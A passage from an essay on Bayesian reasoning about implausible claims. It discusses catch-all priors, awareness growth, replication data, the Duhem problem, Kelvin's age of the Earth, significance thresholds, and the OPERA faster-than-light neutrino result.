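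The pragmatic criteria concern where a hypothesis comes from. Salmon gives negligible priors to the ideas of cranks, and he thinks we may wonder about competent scientists who write outside their field. These criteria need more care than the others. Knowing that a hypothesis comes from a crank helps someone who can't assess its content. Someone who has examined the content properly needs that information less, for the same reason that the engineer no longer needed her sense of strangeness.

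Nothing in Salmon's list penalizes a hypothesis for being unfamiliar. One of his models of a plausible hypothesis is Louis de Broglie's proposal that particles of matter have a wavelength, which is very strange to someone who thinks of particles as tiny balls. Light was already known to behave both as a wave and as a stream of particles, so by symmetry matter might too. Similarly, the pipe engineers should raise their prior for the bacteria if they learn that other bacteria produce acids strong enough to dissolve metal, even though the idea sounds just as odd as before.

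### Difficulties with the catch-all

The figure of 0.3 in the pipe example is artificial. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, agree with Shimony that nobody should give the catch-all a definite number, because it has no content to compare with a theory's. They represent its prior with a symbol for an unknown value strictly between 0 and 1.

It is even harder to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. In a companion paper, *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon calls this problem "utterly intractable", because solving it would mean predicting the future course of science. He avoids it by comparing two known theories. The catch-all then cancels out, as the probability of the evidence does in the odds form of Bayes's rule.

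This method shows only which of two theories is more probable, not whether either is probable. Salmon illustrates the danger with an example from astronomy. Galileo observed that Venus shows a full range of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which the planets and the Sun circle the Earth in a way that would always make Venus look like a crescent. Someone who knew only Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's would have concluded that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe had proposed that the Sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the Sun, and his system predicted the same phases. It also explained why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which Copernicans could explain only by putting the stars at an enormous distance. Salmon thinks Tycho's was the best theory available until Newton. The phases of Venus alone could not have shown that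 Copernicus was closer to the truth.

The reserve can also run out. If every new explanation of the corroded pipes takes a tenth of what remains in the catch-all, the first gets 0.03 and the tenth gets only about 0.012. The order in which people think of hypotheses doesn't show which of them is true, so this can't be right as a fixed rule. Strevens considers "taxing" the existing theories when a new one appears instead. But someone who plans to do this keeps nothing in reserve beforehand, which commits her to betting at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will appear. Strevens also suggests that discovering an unexpected possibility can be a reason to trust the old theories less. That seems right for the engineers. If ten good explanations they had never considered turn up in a month, they have learned that they know less about pipes than they thought, and they should enlarge the catch-all.

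### How credences should change when awareness grows

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose that when people become aware of a new hypothesis, the ratios between their credences in the old ones should stay the same. Suppose engineers without a catch-all think acidic water is twice as probable as stray currents. When they become aware of the bacteria, they should reduce their credence in each old hypothesis by the same proportion, so that acidic water remains twice as probable. The proposal is called "reverse" because ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and divides their probability proportionally among the rest, whereas here probability moves from old possibilities to new ones.

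Wenmackers and Romeijn build a similar rule into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which includes a catch-all. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she began undecided, she should now think carelessness over three million times more probable than care. But both probabilities are so low that she thinks of a new hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and would come out positive on anything.

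That hypothesis makes five positive results certain. If she gives it a prior of 3%, splits the rest equally between the careful and careless kitchens, and ignores the remaining catch-all, the results she already has raise its probability to over 99%. Carelessness is still over three million times more probable than care. A new hypothesis's low prior can therefore matter very little when every familiar explanation fits the evidence badly.

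The rule of fixed ratios works here because contaminated strips have no bearing on whether the kitchen is careful. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, show that the rule fails when a new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then points out that your birthday is coming up and they may be planning a surprise party. Merely becoming aware of this possibility should make an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship.

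Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for keeping the old ratios between your credences when you become aware of a new possibility. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. You know of no other tenant, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" keep their old ratio, they stay equally probable, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero. A sensible repair is to keep only the ratio between Bob and the landlord, which allows, for example, 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the other tenant.

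But the repair gives the wrong answer in a case with the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If heads and the lion had to stay equally probable, any credence in Stonehenge would push heads below 0.5, although you know that the coin is fair. Heads should stay at 0.5 while the lion and Stonehenge share the other half. Background knowledge distinguishes the coin from the singing, because another tenant gives tenants more chances to be the singer, but another design doesn't make a coin more likely to land tails up.

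Philosophers haven't settled how to respond. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, wants to work out how a person's set of possibilities changes before asking how to spread credence over it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can already handle such cases and that there is nothing wrong with catch-alls. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that nobody yet has a satisfactory account. Even if the dispute were settled, fixed ratios would determine only how the old hypotheses compare with each other. The initial credence for the bacteria or the contaminated strips would still depend on the kind of judgement Salmon describes.

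### The case for a low default

Someone might still think that an unfamiliar claim should start with a low prior, since most new hypotheses turn out to be false. There are usually many possible explanations for something, and at most a few are right. Shimony's advice to give explicit hypotheses fairly low priors also rests on the experience that most hypotheses fail.

Adding detail to a claim lowers its prior further. Strevens derives from the probability axioms that a claim can't be more probable than anything it entails. So "bacteria are corroding the pipes" can't be more probable than "something living is corroding the pipes", and "bacteria that came in with the 2019 repairs are corroding the pipes" can't be more probable than either. If a story adds ten details to a claim, and each has an even chance of being right given the claim and the details before it, the whole story is about a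 thousand times less probable than the claim alone.

Being too generous to new hypotheses is also dangerous. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, unlike ordinary Bayesian learning, does not guarantee that a person who keeps collecting evidence will end up agreeing with the true hypothesis. An endless stream of false hypotheses can prevent this, because each is made to fit the existing data perfectly and can displace the true one for a while. Part of the paper's remedy is not to count old data in favor of a new hypothesis that could have been designed to fit them. The food inspector should consider this danger too, though she could easily check her strips for contamination by testing a dish of boiled water.

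These are good reasons for a low default, but they apply equally to new claims that sound ordinary. In a project that reported its results in 2015, psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. Of the 97 that had originally found an effect, only 35 did so again with statistical significance. A count on Replication Index, a researcher's blog, puts the success rate at 43% for 222 significant results from two replication projects (37% in psychology and 51% in other social sciences). A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, but all these claims had passed peer review and had statistical evidence. New claims without such evidence presumably do worse, however ordinary they sound.

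Unfamiliarity alone can't lower a prior. Suppose someone who knows nothing about Saturn's moons hears that Rhea is denser than Tethys. The claim is unfamiliar to her, but so is its denial. If unfamiliarity were a reason for low credence, she would have to give both a low credence, but the two credences must add up to 1. This claim differs from the claim about the bacteria because it has only one alternative, whereas the bacteria are one of many possible causes of corrosion.

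The low default therefore applies to specific hypotheses with many rivals, whether or not the hearer has encountered anything like them. It doesn't apply to broad claims that could be true in many ways. The engineers started with a credence of 0.03 that bacteria were the cause, but 0.3 that it was something none of them had thought of.

### Whether judged implausibility predicts falsehood

Replication studies offer some data on how often implausible claims turn out to be false. In the 2015 psychology project, raters judged how surprising each original result was. The more surprising results were less likely to replicate, but the correlation was only −0.24, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect one. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.33.

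In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Dismissing a finding because it sounded ridiculous would sometimes have been correct. The British Psychological Society describes a study on the effects of looking at a statue, which its own lead author called "outright silly" after it failed to replicate.

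We can turn the 59% into a likelihood ratio. Suppose people are equally good at recognizing findings that will replicate and findings that won't. They then doubt 41% of the findings that replicate and 59% of those that fail, so one person's doubt multiplies the odds that a finding will replicate by 0.41/0.59, or about 0.7. That would lower a credence of 50% to 41%, and a credence of 3% to about 2%.

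The assumption of equal skill makes little difference. If people were trusting, and recognized 69% of the successes but only 49% of the failures, the ratio would be 0.31/0.49, or about 0.63. If they were suspicious and the figures were reversed, it would be about 0.74. In each case, a layperson's doubt is far less informative than the engineers' pipe test, which had a likelihood ratio of 100.

Each further doubter lowers the odds by less than this, because people who have had similar experiences tend to make the same errors.

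Forecasters who pool their information can do much better than a single layperson. The Living Library describes a betting market on 21 social-science studies, in which traders bought and sold shares that paid out if a study replicated. The final prices implied that 63% of the studies would replicate, and 62% did. The 13 studies that replicated had higher prices than the eight that failed. The more recent *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* found a weaker relation. Across the 26 online experiments it repeated, the correlation between forecasters' average beliefs and the outcomes was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.69. Trading seems to have changed the forecasts little, since the beliefs and the market prices had a correlation of 0.90.

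But traders can consider the original study's size and the strength of its evidence as well as the claim's plausibility, so market prices don't measure implausibility alone. Even the laypeople's 59% may partly reflect evidence they couldn't see. If journals accept surprising findings on weaker evidence than dull ones, surprising findings will fail more often partly because their evidence was weak. Hoogeveen and her colleagues do blame a scientific culture that favors newsworthy results, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their work. To that extent, a ratio of 0.7 overstates how much implausibility would count against a claim whose evidence the hearer had already examined.

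There is also little reason to expect the same ratio in other subjects. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a study of biomedical experiments, notes that the features known to predict replication in the social sciences explain only a modest part of the variation and may not generalize to other fields. Laypeople have an unusual advantage in psychology because they spend their lives watching how people behave, and others constantly correct their expectations. Someone who believes that a glance at a statue can transform a person's convictions will have plenty of chances in daily life to find out that she is wrong.

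People get no such correction about the shadows of ball bearings in laboratory light, or about events that would happen for the first time decades from now. Without it, a sense of implausibility might have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, or 1, or even above 1 if the hearer has learned the wrong lessons from a different subject. People could eventually estimate the ratio by keeping score of their predictions, as Scott Alexander suggests, but only for claims that get settled.

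## Conflict with well-confirmed theory

A listener who knows some physics can often judge a claim better by checking it against established theory than by relying on her sense of implausibility. If the claim contradicts a theory, she should consider it no more probable than the theory being false.

### The limit and the share

Write H for the claim and F for the statement that theory T fails in the circumstances that H is about. If H can be true only where T fails, then H entails F and can't be more probable than F:

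P(H) ≤ P(F)

Someone who gives a credence of one in a million to the idea that momentum is not conserved in a metal box full of microwaves can give no higher credence to the EmDrive's claimed thrust.

The claim usually deserves far less than that, because T could fail in many other ways. The exact relation is P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F). Suppose momentum is not conserved in such a box. A physicist might think it 99% likely that the resulting force would be too weak for any instrument to detect. A detectable force might be just as likely to push the box in the opposite direction from the one claimed. The claim's probability is then half of 1% of one in a million, or five in a billion. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 million to make the claim as likely true as false.

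A theory's failure supports a conflicting claim only if the theory fails under the conditions the claim describes. Physicists are nearly certain that Einstein's theory of gravity breaks down somewhere, for example at the centre of a black hole, where it predicts an infinite density. This does not support a claim that a satellite in an ordinary orbit deviates from the theory's predictions.

If a theory T makes a claim H improbable without ruling it out, P(H) can't exceed P(H | T) + P(T is false). For example, if T gives H a probability of 2%, and there is a 1% chance that T is false, the probability of H is at most 3%.

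### Cold fusion

Engineers can be confident that a new bridge will carry a lorry, although no lorry has ever crossed it. They know which properties of a bridge affect its strength, and they have measured how steel with those properties behaves. A record of crossings on other bridges would not be enough to show which differences between the bridges matter. A theory identifies the quantities that an outcome depends on, so tests made in one setting can count as evidence about another.

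Cold fusion shows how much difference this makes. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain. This claim was not extraordinary by Deming's standard of identical trials.

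Physicists had little experience of that experiment, but they knew a great deal about deuterium nuclei. Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, explains that when two of these nuclei fuse, they emit a neutron about half the time. The other half of the time, they emit a proton and leave tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. About once in a million fusions, they stay together as helium-4 and emit a gamma ray. According to *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the Energy Research Advisory Board's report to the US Department of Energy, one watt of heat from fusion would require about a trillion of these reactions every second. On the evening of the announcement, a nuclear physicist told Goodstein that if the claim were true, Pons and Fleischmann would both be dead. They had reported a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

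Physicists had good reasons to expect fusion to yield the same products inside palladium as elsewhere. Goodstein points out that a nucleus is tiny compared with the gaps between atoms in a metal, so it is practically in a vacuum. The newly fused nucleus also breaks up about a billion times faster than anything can happen in the surrounding crystal. These facts count against a reply Deming could make, that palladium was a changed parameter and nobody knew how fusion would behave inside it.

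Another problem was that deuterium nuclei repel each other, which makes fusion rare. At their usual spacing in a deuterium molecule, they fuse at least 10⁴⁰ times too rarely to produce the claimed effects. Bringing them ten times closer would make fusion frequent enough, but the panel found no evidence that deuterium nuclei get any closer in a metal than in an ordinary molecule.

To accept the reports of heat with so little radiation, a physicist would therefore have to believe that something pushed the nuclei together, that they then nearly always formed helium-4, and that the energy went into the metal as heat without any gamma rays. If each of these had a probability of one in a thousand and they were independent, the probability of all three would be one in a billion. But a single unknown process might do all three, and the panel did say that cold fusion would require an entirely new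 nuclear process. If such a process had a probability of one in 100,000, and one chance in ten of having all three effects, the probability of all three would be one in a million.

Nuclear physics thus made cold fusion improbable from the start and predicted radiation that experimenters could look for. The missing neutrons ruled out the known fusion reactions as the source of the heat. The remaining explanations were an unknown reaction or an error in measuring the heat. Such measurements are difficult, and most laboratories that tried the experiment found no excess heat.

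The panel did not say it had disproved every claim. Supporters of cold fusion said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed attempt. The panel opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. This seems sensible, since a cheap test of a very improbable claim can be worth running when the claim, if true, would be important enough.

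### What would have to give way

The limit depends on what would have to be false for the claim to be true. A mathematical proof is the hardest thing to give up. Someone who claims to have squared the circle with a ruler and compasses contradicts a proof from 1882, and could be right only if generations of mathematicians had missed the same mistake. A long calculation that few people have checked is less secure. Laplace made a mistake in calculating the Moon's motion, and the astronomer John Couch Adams corrected it more than sixty years later.

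Conservation laws are almost as hard to give up. Every collision, chemical reaction and orbit tests at least one of them, so physicists have had a great many chances to notice a violation.

Many other theories are well confirmed only within a certain range. In 1890 nobody had tested Newton's mechanics on objects moving close to the speed of light, where it turned out to be wrong. A claim that it failed for cannonballs would have deserved much less credence than a claim that it failed for something a million times faster. Strevens describes a more recent dispute of this kind. Galaxies don't move as the accepted theory of gravity predicts unless unseen "dark matter" makes up about 90% of their mass. A few physicists have proposed changing the theory instead, but only for accelerations very close to zero. Most of their colleagues prefer dark matter, but they don't regard these physicists as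 cranks, as they would if the proposal were to change the theory for falling apples.

An empirical regularity is weaker still if nobody knows why it should hold beyond the cases observed so far. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, and Goodstein recalls that before 1986 it was "well known" that this could never happen above 35 kelvins (−238°C). Then Georg Bednorz and Karl Müller found a new kind of superconductor that worked at 30 kelvins, and within months others worked at up to 100. The supposed limit came from experience with the older superconductors and ideas about how they worked. A physicist in 1985 had reason to doubt a report of superconductivity at 100 kelvins, but much more reason to doubt a report of a machine that created energy.

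When a claim contradicts a belief that most experts share but have no theory to support, the weight of that belief depends on how they came to hold it. The agreement of a hundred plumbers that a certain joint leaks is strong evidence if each learned it from their own mistakes, but it is little more evidence than a single manual provides if they all read it there.

This ranking is rough, and a regularity with millions of varied instances can be safer than a theory with a few tests. Most claims also conflict with several things taken together. If a law L and an assumption A jointly rule out H, then H requires only that one of them be false:

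P(H) ≤ P(L is false) + P(A is false)

Suppose the law has a one in a million chance of being false and the assumption has a one in ten chance. The probability of H can then be at most about 10%. Someone who forgets the assumption and treats H as contradicting the law alone will set this limit 100,000 times too low.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Nearly every test of a theory relies on auxiliary assumptions, which are extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction from the theory. At a minimum, these include the assumption that the instruments work. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of the propositions used to derive it is false. The difficulty of deciding which are false is now called the Duhem problem.

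The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem, which he restates and extends in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example is Laplace's mistake about the Moon. Astronomers had found that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace's calculation seemed to show that Newton's theory explained this, which they regarded as a triumph. When Adams corrected the calculation, the theory no longer gave the right answer. Yet astronomers treated the failure as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the tides slow the Earth's rotation, days get longer, and the Moon appears to speed up when astronomers use the Earth as their clock.

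Dorling asks whether this was reasonable. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences are negligible a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the observed speeding-up can't happen. If the assumption is false, the observation is equally probable whether or not Newton was right, because those influences could account for it. If the assumption is true and Newton's theory is false, the probability of the observation depends on the rival theories, and Dorling judges that only about 2% of the credence in them belonged to ones that would produce an effect of roughly the right size. Most serious rivals predicted no long-term speeding-up, and others predicted far too much.

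The table shows the four combinations. Only the relative sizes of the probabilities in the fourth column matter, so the largest is set at 1.

| Newton's theory | Tidal friction and similar influences | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Not negligible | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 |
| False | Negligible | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
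| False | Not negligible | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 |

The posterior for each row is its prior multiplied by its relative probability, divided by the total of these products, 0.4012. The credence in Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the credence that tidal friction and similar influences are negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Newton's theory survives even when it starts with the lower prior. Dorling checks this by giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption 0.9. The theory then falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067, so nearly all the blame still falls on the assumption, even though it began as the more probable of the two. The theory is protected because its rivals did no better. If every rival had predicted the speeding-up, the same priors would have produced the opposite result, with the theory falling from 0.6 to 0.13 and the assumption only from 0.9 to 0.78.

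Dorling thinks this is why the same defence often fails in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline. When they rose instead, his followers could blame an auxiliary assumption, but many rival theories had predicted the rise.

Strevens compares a successful rescue of a theory with a hopeless one. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Adams and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier each dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet and calculated where another would have to be, and astronomers then found Neptune. In the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that giant comets had passed close to the Earth in biblical times and caused worldwide upheavals. To explain why so few people had recorded them, he proposed that humanity had collectively repressed the memory. Both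 rescues replaced an auxiliary assumption after the theory had run into trouble. Strevens says they differ because Newton's theory was much more probable than the assumption that there were no more planets, whereas Velikovsky's was much less probable than the assumption that people would remember a worldwide catastrophe.

### Mayo's objection

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (1996) denies that Dorling has solved anything. She compares his calculation to a homework problem in which the answer is known and the task is to find probabilities that produce it. A scientist who swapped the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout the calculation would blame the theory. The calculation doesn't show which scientist has the right probabilities, so answering Duhem's question still requires deciding that. She also notes that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves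 only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of.

Mayo doesn't think that the failed prediction justified a credence as low as 0.003 in the auxiliary assumption, either. In her view, the evidence for the assumption was too weak for anyone to blame Newton's theory, but that isn't positive evidence that tidal friction was responsible. To get such evidence, scientists have to test the assumption separately. They tested a different auxiliary assumption this way after the solar eclipse of 1919, when one set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the Sun would bend starlight. The astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Supporters of Newton were suspicious because he was known to favour Einstein, but a detailed analysis of the data justified his explanation by showing that the mirror was at fault.

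Dorling's reversed example partly answers this, because the priors of the theory and the assumption can change a good deal without changing the verdict. But the verdict depends heavily on the 2% figure, which is also an estimate of someone's beliefs and covers theories that nobody had invented yet. Mayo is right that a scientist can't defend this number just by reporting that she believes it. The scientist could defend it partly by working out what the known rivals predict, as Laplace did for theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed.

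Mayo's advice to test auxiliary assumptions separately is good for Bayesians too. An independent measurement of tidal friction would help settle the matter more than arguing over whether its prior should be 0.4 or 0.1. Lord Kelvin's case shows what can happen when a scientist is too sure of an auxiliary assumption to look for such a test.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was one of the founders of thermodynamics. In 1867 he asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay how long geological history had lasted. Ramsay could suggest no limit, and he accepted ten billion years when Kelvin proposed it. Kelvin complained in *Of Geological Dynamics* that British popular geology was in "direct opposition to the principles of Natural Philosophy", meaning physics.

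American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains how Kelvin calculated the Earth's age. He assumed that it began as a uniformly hot ball and had been cooling from the outside ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed. Underground measurements showed a rise of about 36°C per kilometre. From this, an initial temperature of 3,900°C and laboratory measurements of how rocks conduct heat, Kelvin obtained an age of between 24 million and 400 million years. If the Earth had been cooling this way for its true age of 4.5 billion years, the rise would be only about 5°C per kilometre.

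A separate calculation seemed to confirm the result. Kelvin knew of only one plausible source of the Sun's energy, the gravitational energy released when the Sun formed, and this would have lasted no more than 100 million years.

Lord Kelvin was right that the Earth's age couldn't be unlimited, because a hot body with a finite store of energy cools. But conservation of energy alone didn't rule out an age of billions of years. To rule that out, he also had to assume, among other things, that the Earth was rigid and had the same physical properties throughout, and that neither the Earth nor the Sun had an undiscovered source of energy.

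John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, criticized the assumptions about the Earth's interior in 1895. If heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior would keep supplying heat to the outer layer, and the temperature there would keep rising steeply with depth for far longer. Perry calculated that a solid shell 50 kilometres thick over a freely circulating fluid was consistent with any age up to two or three billion years. Kelvin knew from the tides in the solid Earth that much of the interior was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years. Cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used as a demonstration in his lectures on light, similarly resists a quick blow but lets a bullet sink through it in a year.

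Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and Kelvin attacked this suggestion. In the reply printed as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he cited measurements showing that basalt and marble conducted heat about equally well at different temperatures, and that some other rocks conducted it less well when hot. He then reduced his estimate to about 24 million years. He ended by quoting the American geologist Clarence King, who thought the agreement between the ages of the Sun and the Earth put the burden of proof on anyone who believed in a much older Earth. The measurements fairly answered the suggestion about conductivity, but they had no bearing on whether the interior could flow.

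An article in American Scientist argues that Kelvin went wrong because of the assumption Perry had criticized, not because he didn't know about radioactivity, as people often say. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactivity releases heat. But in a rigid Earth, conduction could bring heat to the surface from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years. That layer contains about 5% of the volume of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, and so only a small part of the radioactive heat. Adding this heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer.

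Invented numbers can illustrate how confident a physicist in 1890 could reasonably have been. Suppose she gave a one in ten chance that heat moves through the Earth's interior by some means other than conduction, and a one in ten chance that the Sun has an undiscovered source of energy. A billion years of rivers and living things would require both, so if the two were independent, she could give an Earth that old a probability of at most 1%. If the rock strata were 200 times more probable on an old Earth than on a young one, they could raise that 1% to about 67%. But if she thought an old Earth contradicted the conservation of energy itself, and so set the limit at one in a million, the same strata would raise it to only 0.02%.

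Perry's argument should have increased her credence that heat moved in some other way. If it rose to one half, the limit on her credence in an old Earth would have gone from 1% to 5% before she took the strata into account. After 1903, physicists knew from radioactivity that matter could hold a large, previously unsuspected store of energy, although the Sun runs on nuclear fusion rather than radioactive decay. If this weakened her other assumption and raised her credence in an unknown source of solar energy to one half as well, the limit would have reached 25%. Radioactivity later gave geologists a way to date rocks directly, and by the middle of the twentieth century they no longer needed to estimate the Earth's age from its heat.

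## How physicists weigh results that contradict established law

Kelvin's dispute with the geologists lasted for decades and drew on many kinds of evidence. In particle physics, a conflict with established theory often rests on one precise measurement, published with the probability of getting such a result by chance. That probability can be tiny without making the measurement believable, because it doesn't account for the possibility of an unnoticed fault.

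### What sigmas measure

Repeated measurements of the same thing scatter around an average, and physicists describe the scatter by its standard deviation, or sigma (σ). The significance of a result is the number of sigmas between it and what the accepted theory predicts. If errors follow the bell curve, chance alone produces a result at least three sigmas too high about once in 740 attempts, and at least five sigmas too high about once in 3.5 million. Statisticians call such a probability a p-value.

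By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigmas, partly because they look in so many places. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), physicists who examine 100,000 possible bumps in their graphs every year should expect a five-sigma fluke about once in 35 years. They should expect more than a hundred three-sigma flukes every year. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, the significance of the bump was 5.9 sigmas at its own mass, but only 5.1 after allowing for all the other masses where a bump could have appeared.

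A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the accepted theory is true, not the probability that the theory is true. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives an example in which a five-sigma excess can favour either the accepted theory or a new particle. An experiment should record one event if the accepted theory is right and ten if the particle exists. It records ten, which is a five-sigma result and strong evidence for the particle. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100. Suppose it then records 31 events. That is still five sigma above the accepted theory's prediction, but it is so far below 100 that the likelihood ratio favours the accepted theory by about 120 million to one. Since 31 events fit neither hypothesis, a physicist should suspect something both leave out, such as a miscalculated background.

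Sigma also depends on the experimenters' estimate of their errors. Some errors are statistical and shrink as data accumulate. Others are systematic and push every reading the same way, as a slow clock would. Experimenters can include a systematic error in sigma only if they have thought of it. If they estimate the systematic errors at half their true size, and these errors dominate the total, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma result. Lyons points out that the p-value for 2.5 sigma is about 20,000 times larger than for five sigma.

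### The ceiling set by the error hypothesis

The error hypothesis is that a reported result comes from a mistake, a fault or deceit. It limits how far any single result can raise a person's credence. Suppose a claim H contradicts a well-confirmed law. Let p be the probability of a fluke as large as the reported effect, and let e be the probability of an unrecognised fault that would produce the same data. If H is false, the data could still arise in either way, with a total probability of about p + e. The likelihood ratio is highest if H makes the data certain, and even then it is only 1/(p + e), which is less than 1/e. Therefore:

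posterior odds < prior odds / e

If a claim has a prior probability of one in a million, and there is a 1% chance of a fault that would produce the same result even if the claim were false, the result can't raise the odds on the claim above about 1 in 10,000. More sigmas hardly change this limit. The likelihood ratio is at most 88 at three sigmas and 99.997 at five, and it can't exceed 100 even at fifty.

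Meanwhile, the credence that there was a fault rises from 1% to about 99.99%. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this point in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), using a series of telepathy experiments. A Mrs Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times. Chance would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, but the experimenters reported 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations more. This did not convince Jaynes of telepathy, because other explanations, including errors and cheating, accounted for the data just as well. He had given them low probabilities at first, but not nearly as low as telepathy's. The stronger the report, the more it raised his credence in these explanations. Such suspicion was reasonable, since Betty Markwick showed in 1978 that Samuel Soal, who ran the experiments, had manipulated the records of a related series.

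Physicists can still come to accept such a result, because there are two ways to raise the ceiling. One is to look for faults. If experimenters check their equipment so thoroughly that e falls from 1% to 0.1%, the maximum odds rise tenfold. The other is to repeat the measurement with independent apparatus. Suppose two experiments each have an independent 1% chance of a fault that would produce the effect. The chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000, so together they can raise the odds on H to 1 in 100. A third such experiment can bring the odds to even, and a fourth to 100 to 1. The true ceiling may be higher, since two unrelated faults would seldom produce errors of the same size.

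Suppose the odds that an effect is real start at one in a million, and there is one chance in a thousand that the experiments share a faulty clock or calculation that would produce the same result. The odds then can't rise above 1 in 1,000, however many laboratories report the effect.

### Faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Neutrinos have almost no mass and pass easily through rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced a beam of them, and OPERA's detector caught a few 730 kilometres away, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Physicists had built the detector to see neutrinos change from one type into another, but it could also measure their speed.

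*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the speed was measured. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and GPS receivers and atomic clocks kept the two sites synchronised to within about two nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light would take 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip. Because each burst of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, the physicists couldn't tell exactly when a particular neutrino had set out. Instead, they recorded the shape of every burst and worked out which time shift best matched it to the arrival times of about 15,000 neutrinos.

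The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which would make them about 25 parts per million faster. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. The combined error is about 10 nanoseconds, so the effect was six sigma, which has a probability of about one in a billion of arising by chance. The collaboration had searched for a fault for months without finding one. It asked other physicists to examine the work, and CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* said that earlier tests of relativity made a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation.

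One of the strongest of these tests came from an exploding star, supernova 1987A. Its light and neutrinos reached the Earth within hours of each other in 1987, after travelling about 168,000 years. If those neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's appeared to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The observations limit any difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light to two parts in a billion, less than a ten-thousandth of OPERA's figure. But the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so someone could reply that only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light.

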